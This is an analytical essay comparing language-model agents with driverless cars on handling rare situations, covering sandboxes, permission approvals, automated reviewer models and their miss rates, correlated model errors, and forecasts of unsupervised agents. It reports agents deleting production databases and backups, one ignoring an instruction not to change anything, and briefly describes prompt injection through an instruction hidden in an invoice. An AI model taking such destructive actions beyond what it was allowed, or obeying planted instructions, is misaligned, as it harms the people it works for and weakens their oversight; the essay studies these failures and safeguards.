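These results suggest that asking an agent to check its work does little unless the check targets the actual mistake. But Agarwal and Jain wrote the rules after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rules would help with new tasks. Engineers have to see a failure before they can write a rule for it, as with a car company's data loop.

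### Random slips and unusual situations

When an agent succeeds on one of two identical attempts and fails on the other, the situation can't explain the difference. Repeated runs of the same task, as in *FIRE* and the consistency tests, therefore measure random failure. An agent could complete every task in a benchmark 100 times in a row and still mishandle an expired gift card if no task involved one. METR's time horizons combine random failures with failures on tasks the agent can never do, and neither kind has to involve anything unusual.

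Tests that change the situation come closer to measuring how agents handle rare situations. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, tools had a 20% chance of failing, for example by timing out or returning an error. Most models coped well with these failures, and they also coped with changes to data formats, such as a renamed field that gave a departure time as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".

Rewording a request without changing its meaning caused more trouble. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. An airline agent in τ-bench has only a few valid actions, so it often takes the same one even if it reads the request slightly differently. An agent searching the open web for GAIA can end up running a different search and finding different sources.

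The τ-bench analysis also checked whether agents verified the customer's identity and whether they broke the airline's rules in response to emotional appeals, false claims of authority or threats to complain. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. An older model, GPT-4o, judged the violations, so some may be misclassified.

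All of these disturbances came from a list the researchers wrote. An agent that recovers from a timeout, which is a common fault, may still fail when a supplier replaces its whole ordering system. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their tests leave out many such changes.

Tests of the autumn 2026 models have used more varied work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. In METR's November tests, models designed evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. These are failures of quality on open-ended work, which could happen on every attempt, so a high pass^k wouldn't rule them out.

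The best measurement of unfamiliar failures is still Li and colleagues' study of recorded coding sessions, in which new kinds of failure kept appearing. Repeating the same sessions would have shown more about how often known failures happen, but little about situations nobody had recorded.

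## Permissions, approvals and handovers for language-model agents

A company doesn't have to predict every mistake its agent will make if most mistakes are easy to undo or somebody can stop them in time. The strongest protection is to limit what the agent can access. An agent whose account can only read a database can't delete anything from it, even if it misunderstands its instructions. These limits work like a self-driving car's operational design domain, but they are easier to enforce because a computer can check every request against a list of permissions.

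Developers also run coding agents in sandboxes, which are isolated workspaces that limit what an action can affect once it is running. Anthropic distinguishes these from permission settings, which decide whether an action runs and whether the user must agree first. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the sandbox for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent can read files and write inside the project folder, but the sandbox blocks internet access by default. The sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that couldn't do damage outside the sandbox.

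Some designs require approval only for changes that are hard to undo or that reach beyond the project. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, agents can read logs and edit the user's project files freely, but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder or submitting a job. Anthropic's desktop agent can also have access to a folder where it can read and write files but not delete them.

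Few agent actions seem to be irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by its business customers' agents, and classified 0.8% as irreversible, such as emails to customers. Agents with at least one safeguard took 80% of all the actions. But 0.8% is still nearly 8,000 actions, and almost half of the sample was software engineering, where changes are unusually easy to undo.

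### A vague request to a coding agent

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told a coding agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, some stored only on one person's computer and others on a server the whole team uses. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local ones.

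If the agent's account can't delete shared branches, the command fails. If it can, an approval rule can hold the command until the user has seen it. If the user approves it by mistake, a colleague who still has a copy of a branch can restore it. A better safeguard would be for the agent to ask which branches the user meant, listing who last changed each one and when. The user knows what they wanted and could answer in seconds, but the agent couldn't work it out through coding skill alone.

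Sometimes the only safeguard is a user who is watching. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, includes one in which a user asked an agent to update a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The agent started running installation commands instead. The user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

### A refund that doesn't fit the rules

In the earlier example of the shop's refund agent, a customer returns a £100 coat, having paid £60 by bank card and £40 with a gift card that has since expired. The shop's software caps the refund on each payment at its original amount. The agent refunds the £60, but the gift-card refund fails. The cap leaves the agent no permitted way to finish, so it passes the case to an employee. Otherwise, it might have put the whole £100 on the bank card, and the shop would have struggled to get the extra £40 back.

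The handover needs to include what the agent has already done. If the agent reports only that a refund failed, the employee might refund the full £100, and the customer would end up with £160. If it reports that the £60 has gone through and only the £40 needs a decision, the employee can issue a new gift card in a minute. The shop could then turn that decision into a rule. Once the agent applies the rule reliably to other expired cards, the shop has covered a situation it used to route around.

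Companies often judge language-model agents by the share of conversations they finish without staff, but this overstates the labour saved because the agents take the easy cases. Suppose two-thirds of a shop's conversations would take an employee 4 minutes each and the rest 12 minutes. An agent that handles all the 4-minute conversations resolves 67% of the total but saves only 40% of the staff's time. The conversations counted as finished may also include some in which the customer gave up.

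Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example. In February 2024 it announced that its assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and equated this to the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It kept the assistant, and in November 2025 it put the assistant's work at the equivalent of 853 staff. Klarna seems to have concluded that it had automated the right conversations but provided too little help for the others. All of these figures are the company's own, and none measures how often the assistant gave a wrong answer.

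### How long coding agents work alone

There is much more evidence about how people supervise coding agents. Anthropic's February study found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for those with around ten sessions. (A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop.) They had largely moved from approving each step to intervening when something went wrong.

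The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. This increase was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each user message led to around ten actions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

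People have since delegated larger jobs. OpenAI estimates that in May 2026 more than 70% of users gave Codex, its coding agent, a task that would take a person over an hour.

Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than users interrupted it. The commonest reasons were as follows:

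| Why the agent stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

This suggests that the agent has some ability to detect when a task is difficult. But the study counted only the times it asked, not the times it should have asked and didn't. That count is also missing for self-driving cars. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 65% said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. In those cases the agent had presumably carried on without asking.

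### Approving without reading

Claude Code's users approved 93% of its permission requests in Anthropic's earlier figures, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so someone who read each one carefully would also approve most of them. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. A plan is easier to judge than a single command, and it appears once instead of every few seconds. Some products rely more on this kind of review. The coding agent Devin, for example, asks for approval of its plan and again when the code is ready, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

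Many developers say they approve requests without reading them closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Neither sample was representative, and people may overstate how careful they are.

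Anthropic measured the effect directly by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them its purpose. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone with real data to lose. But that can't explain the decline during the session. The decline is the most important result for rare situations, because an unusual request usually comes after many ordinary ones.

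Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers check agents' actions more closely. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents. Developers who reviewed code carefully were only slightly less likely than others to approve actions this way (61% compared with 67%).

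Even a careful user may not have enough information to judge an approval request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents' problems with users' files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and uninformative requests played a part in 31. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine whatever the script contains.

Standing rules could reduce the number of decisions, but people find it hard to write rules for situations they haven't met. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares such rules with approving each action and with automated review. Salerno and colleagues report that, among 113 people who supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, the rules stopped fewer overreaching actions than either alternative. People set most of their rules to "ask", and then approved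 most of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

Slower, more deliberate consultation has a different weakness, because a company that asks an expert for an independent judgement may get the agent's suggestion back. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked through a statistical problem with an agent that favoured a randomly assigned option at each decision. They chose that option 86% of the time. The decisions had more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake.

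Agents also produce more work than people can check. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

### Deleted databases

*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reported that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the database of a startup called PocketOS in nine seconds. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, using a Claude Opus model. According to *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), the agent was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the company's code. It used the key to delete the production database, which served real customers, along with its backups.

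The mistake took nine seconds, so nobody watching the agent could have stopped it. If Smith's account is right, the agent could read the key, the key allowed deletion, and it also worked on the backups. Preventing any one of these would have saved at least a copy of the data. The key's access to backups is the easiest to overlook, because backups that the same key can delete still protect against a broken disk.

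SecurityLab, a Russian news site, reported that in July 2026 an agent using Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. Wiping a test database is routine, and the command can look the same for a real one, so a person approving it might have made the same mistake. A separate account for each database would have stopped the agent without anyone having to notice the difference.

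Such accidents have continued. In October, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) described an agent that reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show. The agent had access to the production server, according to *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware).

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a programming platform, deleted the production database of the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to change anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced that the platform would automatically separate development databases from production ones, and that it was working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss. Separating the databases protects production data even when the agent ignores an instruction like Lemkin's.

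### Approval by a second model

To address careless approval, Anthropic has another model do most of the approving. In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit the project without a check. Riskier actions, such as running commands, go to a reviewing model, which compares each one with what the user asked for. The reviewing model doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a plausible one could lead it to approve a mistake.

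In the review, a quick first check blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first one blocked. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first check alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second check reduced this to 0.4%, but it also let more dangerous actions through. On 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few examples, the true miss rate with both checks could be about 9% to 30%.

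In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might overwrite the code's shared history, which the user had not asked for.

If dangerous actions are rare, most blocks will still be false alarms, as with a car's detector of unfamiliar situations. But a coding agent usually tries another approach when the reviewer blocks it, so it can tolerate far more false alarms than a car that has to stop for each one.

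Anthropic also gave the dangerous commands from its experiment with testers to the reviewer, which blocked 89% of them, compared with the testers' 13.6%. Requiring both the tester and the reviewer to approve each command would have stopped 89.6%, so the human check would have added almost nothing. In August 2026 the company began making auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

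Anthropic sells the product, and its experiment used commands that were clearly dangerous. Its comparison of real sessions also favors auto mode but is weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

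Auto mode did much worse on a harder test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a trial of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for work on computer systems, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of these were changes to project files, which auto mode's automated reviewer never checks. The requests were far more ambiguous than normal work, so 81% isn't an estimate of how often auto mode fails in practice. But an agent most needs a second opinion when a request is unclear, and the reviewer can misread the request too. Replacing the human approver therefore shifts some of the rare situations from the agent to its reviewer.

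Auto mode still relies on people for some of the decisions it can't make. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If auto mode's reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running unattended, it shuts down instead.

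## What this record predicts for agents without human backup

A coding agent in auto mode can work for long stretches without anyone approving its actions, but it can still ask a person for help, as a driverless car can. "Without humans" can mean that nobody watches each action, that nobody is on call to help, or that nobody repairs the system after it fails. People who disagree about how soon agents will work alone often have different meanings in mind.

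Driverless cars already work within their operational design domains with nobody watching each action. But all seven developers who replied to Markey keep people on call. Waymo (2026) says its on-call staff include a US team that coordinates with emergency crews and manages the aftermath of collisions. Driverless cars also depend on people for repairs. Engineers wrote the fixes for school buses and closed lanes, and Fortune (2026) reports that companies will need about 190 workers to build and service every 1,000 driverless cars they deploy in a year.

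Watching takes roughly one person per machine, while the number of people on call depends on how often the machines send requests for help. Repairing the software takes about as much work for ten copies as for ten thousand. A company therefore saves most of the labour when it stops watching, and would save much less by removing the on-call staff.

### The case that people will stay on call

The argument from driving has four premises:

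1. New kinds of situation will keep appearing, however much experience a system has.
2. The system won't be able to handle some of them.
3. Some of those will be too urgent or too costly to leave unresolved.
4. Only a person can resolve them.

If all four are true, somebody has to stay on call.

There is strong evidence that new situations will keep appearing, because the chance of meeting one not seen before falls slowly when many situations are each rare, and because the world keeps changing. But this doesn't tell us how often they will appear. A company that handles 10,000 tasks a day and needs human help with one in 10 million would need it once every two or three years, and might prefer to find a contractor when that happens.

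Waymo's record supports the premise that a system will fail to handle some new situations. After more than 200 million miles without a driver, its cars were still entering closed freeway lanes. Whether an unresolved case can wait depends on the job.

The claim that only a person can help is the weakest. Until recently, no machine could look at a picture from a stopped car and work out that the object ahead was an empty bag, so companies had to hire people to do it. That is poor evidence that they will still need people once machines can do it too.

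Koopman is the best-known defender of the argument. In a February 2025 post, updated in 2026, Koopman forecast that robotaxis would not fully replace human drivers, including remote staff, this decade, and probably not in the next. One reason is that even a perfectly safe car will sometimes get stuck because it refuses to continue. The forecast has held so far, since Waymo has expanded to 15 metropolitan areas with people on call in all of them. But Koopman makes an exception for a major innovation in autonomous driving, so a much better model could change the outcome.

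### The case that the calls will stop

The opposite argument is that machines can share what they learn. A human driver who has a near miss teaches nobody else, whereas Waymo installed its school-bus hotfix across its fleet in 12 days. But mistakes also spread across a fleet, as the fault behind that hotfix did.

A second argument is that general models will have less to learn in each new field. In October 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, that much of the long effort in driving went into basic perception and common sense, which language models now provide from the start. Moving an agent into a new field might then be like moving a self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy only partly agreed, saying the models still made too many mistakes and had too many gaps.

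Karpathy soon became more optimistic about coding agents, writing in a February 2026 post reproduced by Willison (2026) that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Even so, The Decoder quotes him as saying that they still need human direction, judgement and oversight. His comments strongly support the claim that general models bring faster progress, but not the claim that agents can work without human backup.

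The remaining argument is that requests for help will become too rare to matter. Karpathy calls progress in reliability a "march of nines", where going from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. His team at Tesla gained two or three nines in about five years, or one every 1.7 to 2.5 years. An agent that now needs help with one task in 100 would need five more nines to reach one in 10 million. At the same pace, that would take 8 to 12 years.

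The power law predicts that, with experience alone, each nine takes more work than the last. With a = 2, each tenfold cut in surprises takes a hundred times as much experience. Each nine would take the same time only if total experience kept growing exponentially. If it grew tenfold every year, for example, each nine would take two years. A company that has to build cars can't sustain that growth for long. A software developer can sustain it for longer, because another copy of an agent costs far less than another car.

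### Where software agents have it easier

Patel and Karpathy agreed that software should spread faster than self-driving cars. A car's model has to react within a fraction of a second, while an agent can often use a much larger model and take minutes to decide. An agent can stop without blocking a road and undo many of its actions. It can also check its work before anyone relies on it, though this helps only if the check can find the mistake.

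Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how coding agents perform when nobody else checks their work. They turned the histories of 140 open-source projects into 280 chains of 20 coding requests. An agent received each request in a fresh conversation and worked on whatever code the earlier requests had left. Hidden tests graded every step, but the agent never saw the results. On average, ten models completed 95% of the requests when given them individually, but only 51% of the chains.

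The main problem was mistakes the agents hadn't noticed, rather than the quality of their code. After such a mistake, the next request failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often than it did when the agent started from code by human developers. When the earlier work had passed its tests, agents did almost as well on their own code as on the developers' code.

A small amount of outside help made a difference. When the researchers told the agent only that verification had failed after each failed request and let it try one repair, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. Even when the check wrongly rejected one in ten correct pieces of work, the share fell by at most 2 points.

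The models are also improving quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) completed 39% of the chains, Opus 5 (July) completed 62%, and Opus 5.5 (September) completed 67%. If lasting mistakes are independent, a 67% completion rate corresponds to about one lasting mistake in every 50 requests. Completing 99% of the chains would require about one in 2,000, a rate about 40 times lower.

### Where they have it harder

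Driving is a single task with a clear purpose, and a company can draw its limits on a map. Karpathy points out that driving is one of thousands of things people do, and that even general software engineering is broader. A company can restrict what an agent's account may do, but it can't easily list the requests that customers will make.

People also try to trick agents, for example by hiding an instruction in an invoice that tells the agent to change a supplier's bank details. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An attacker looks for a situation the agent handles badly and creates it on purpose, so how often it came up in the past doesn't predict how often it will come up in the future. People trick self-driving cars too, for instance by putting traffic cones on them, but they have to be near the car to do it. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their tests,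 so their reliability scores measure how agents perform when nobody is trying to trick them.

Many copies of an agent can share a blind spot, so a trick that works on one will probably work on the others. Together, the copies also make mistakes more often than one person would. Patel says human drivers make a mistake about once every seven years. A thousand copies working at human speed do seven years of work in about two and a half days. If each copy made one serious mistake in seven years of work, the company would have two or three to deal with each week.

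### A stronger model as the backup

If a model can answer the questions that people now answer, a company could put a stronger model on call instead. Suppose the first system fails in one case in 1,000 and the backup fails in one case in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail in one case in 100,000. But if the backup fails in half of the cases that defeat the first system, both fail in one case in 2,000, so the backup has only halved the failures. In general:

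chance that both fail = chance that the first fails × chance that the backup fails when the first has failed

The backup can have the same overall error rate in both examples, 10,000 mistakes in a million cases. Of the 1,000 cases where the first system needs help, the backup gets 10 wrong in one example and 500 wrong in the other. A company that tests the backup on ordinary cases will find that it is right 99% of the time in either example, so the company won't know which one it faces.

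Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models in one set of 71 both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, lower than the best single model's 90.5%.

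These figures can't be used directly in the formula, because they cover only questions that the models got wrong. But they show that agreement between models is weak evidence that their answer is right.

Studies of programs come closer to what the formula needs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, compared with only 24% when one model wrote all five. The programs' failures overlapped even more on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed, so voting may help less in rare situations. However, most of the models were small or old by late 2026, and the stronger ones had more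 distinctive failures.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote the same program, and their versions often failed on the same inputs. In the repeat, coding agents wrote 48 versions, and the researchers ran each on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed on 429 inputs, while about 115 such inputs would be expected if the versions failed independently.

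Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single versions to 131 across all possible groups of three. But 68% of the groups never failed, so the rest failed about 416 times each on average. Voting could correct a mistake made by one program, but not one shared by two of the three. The most common shared mistake was calculating the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

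A backup stronger than the first system should do better than these votes among roughly equal systems. Cuadron and Gupta found that stronger models completed more of the requests, but not different ones. On the first attempt, all ten models failed on the same 16% of chains, whereas independent failures would have produced less than one such chain. A strong model could therefore take over many of the questions that a weaker one now sends to people. When the strongest model fails, no better model is available, and the others are likely to fail too.

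Another problem with using the second model as a reviewer is that it may miss the mistake. Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether finished code was correct, and the models were right 53% of the time. The lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Checking whether a command is dangerous seems easier, since the reviewer in Anthropic's experiment caught 89% of the dangerous ones.

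A reviewing agent can share the first agent's weaknesses, and *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) warns that it can also inherit a misreading of the task from the first agent's code, explanations or tests. Plausible errors are also hard to spot. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with faulty tools in which agents flagged 91% of explicit errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked reasonable.

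A backup is more independent if it has different information from the agent. A test suite can show that a program crashes, and a customer can explain what they meant, and neither kind of help requires greater intelligence than the agent's. Such information may be much of what human helpers contribute, and a model with access to it could provide the same help. But a model couldn't replace a manager whose approval the company requires. The shop's agent escalated the expired gift card because it had no permitted way to pay the last £40, and a more intelligent model with the same permissions would have had to escalate it too.

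### How the forecasts have done

Forecasts about driverless cars have been wrong in both directions. In April 2019, Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. By July 2026, its robotaxis had driven just over 380,000 miles without a supervisor. In January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024.

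Brooks's forecast could still be right if "driverless" also excludes remote staff. Waymo was able to start early partly because it chose the area and put people on call, so it didn't have to cover every situation first. One Waymo employee on duty for 43 cars can't be doing the work of 43 drivers, so Karpathy overstated the role of remote staff when he said in 2025 that companies hadn't really removed the driver but had "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them".

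Waymo's leaders have been more cautious than Musk about how easily a supervised system can become an unsupervised one. According to a summary by Buteau, co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov says that new AI methods make early demonstrations easier, but developers still have to work through the long tail of rare situations step by step. Google's original project took about 18 months, until around 2010, to pass its first two tests: 100,000 autonomous miles and ten 100-mile routes without intervention. Its public driverless service opened in 2020.

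Cheeky Pint's *The 20-year journey to fully autonomous cars with Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo* (2026) describes Dolgov's view that cars needing human supervision will never naturally evolve into robotaxis. Lambert's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo called that route a "false summit" in August. Waymo competes with Tesla, so it has an interest in saying this, but Tesla's mileage so far gives the claim some support. Coding agents have moved from supervised to unsupervised work more easily, since users could let them do more and still undo it.

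Expectations for general agents change too quickly to be a good guide. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) says he recorded a video about why many experts had become less confident that human-level AI was near. By the time it came out, opinion was already shifting back, partly because models had begun to complete software tasks that take a professional a full day. But a task usually falls within a model's time horizon if the model succeeds 50% of the time, so these results are weak evidence about whether an agent could work with nobody on call.

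Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who worked on Rabanser and colleagues' tests, don't give a date, but they argue that an agent needs to be more reliable the more autonomy it has. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, but would be unacceptable if its output took effect immediately. Cuadron and Gupta's later results support this, though the rapid improvement between versions of Claude Opus suggests that reliability may no longer be lagging as much as it did.

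### People ask for help too

An agent that never needed help would be more self-sufficient than human employees. A lorry driver with a burst tyre calls a breakdown service, and a junior doctor phones a consultant about an unusual scan. Koopman notes that human drivers also have to muddle through situations they have never seen before. People don't usually consider drivers unreliable for slowing down to think in those situations.

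A fairer test is whether an agent needs help no more often than a competent person in the same job, asks at the right moments, and does no harm while it waits. An agent could pass this test and still have a person on call. It could also work for long periods with nobody on call if its mistakes were easy to undo and its unfinished tasks could wait. For example, a shop could let its refund agent run overnight, because the customer with the expired gift card can wait until morning for the last £40.
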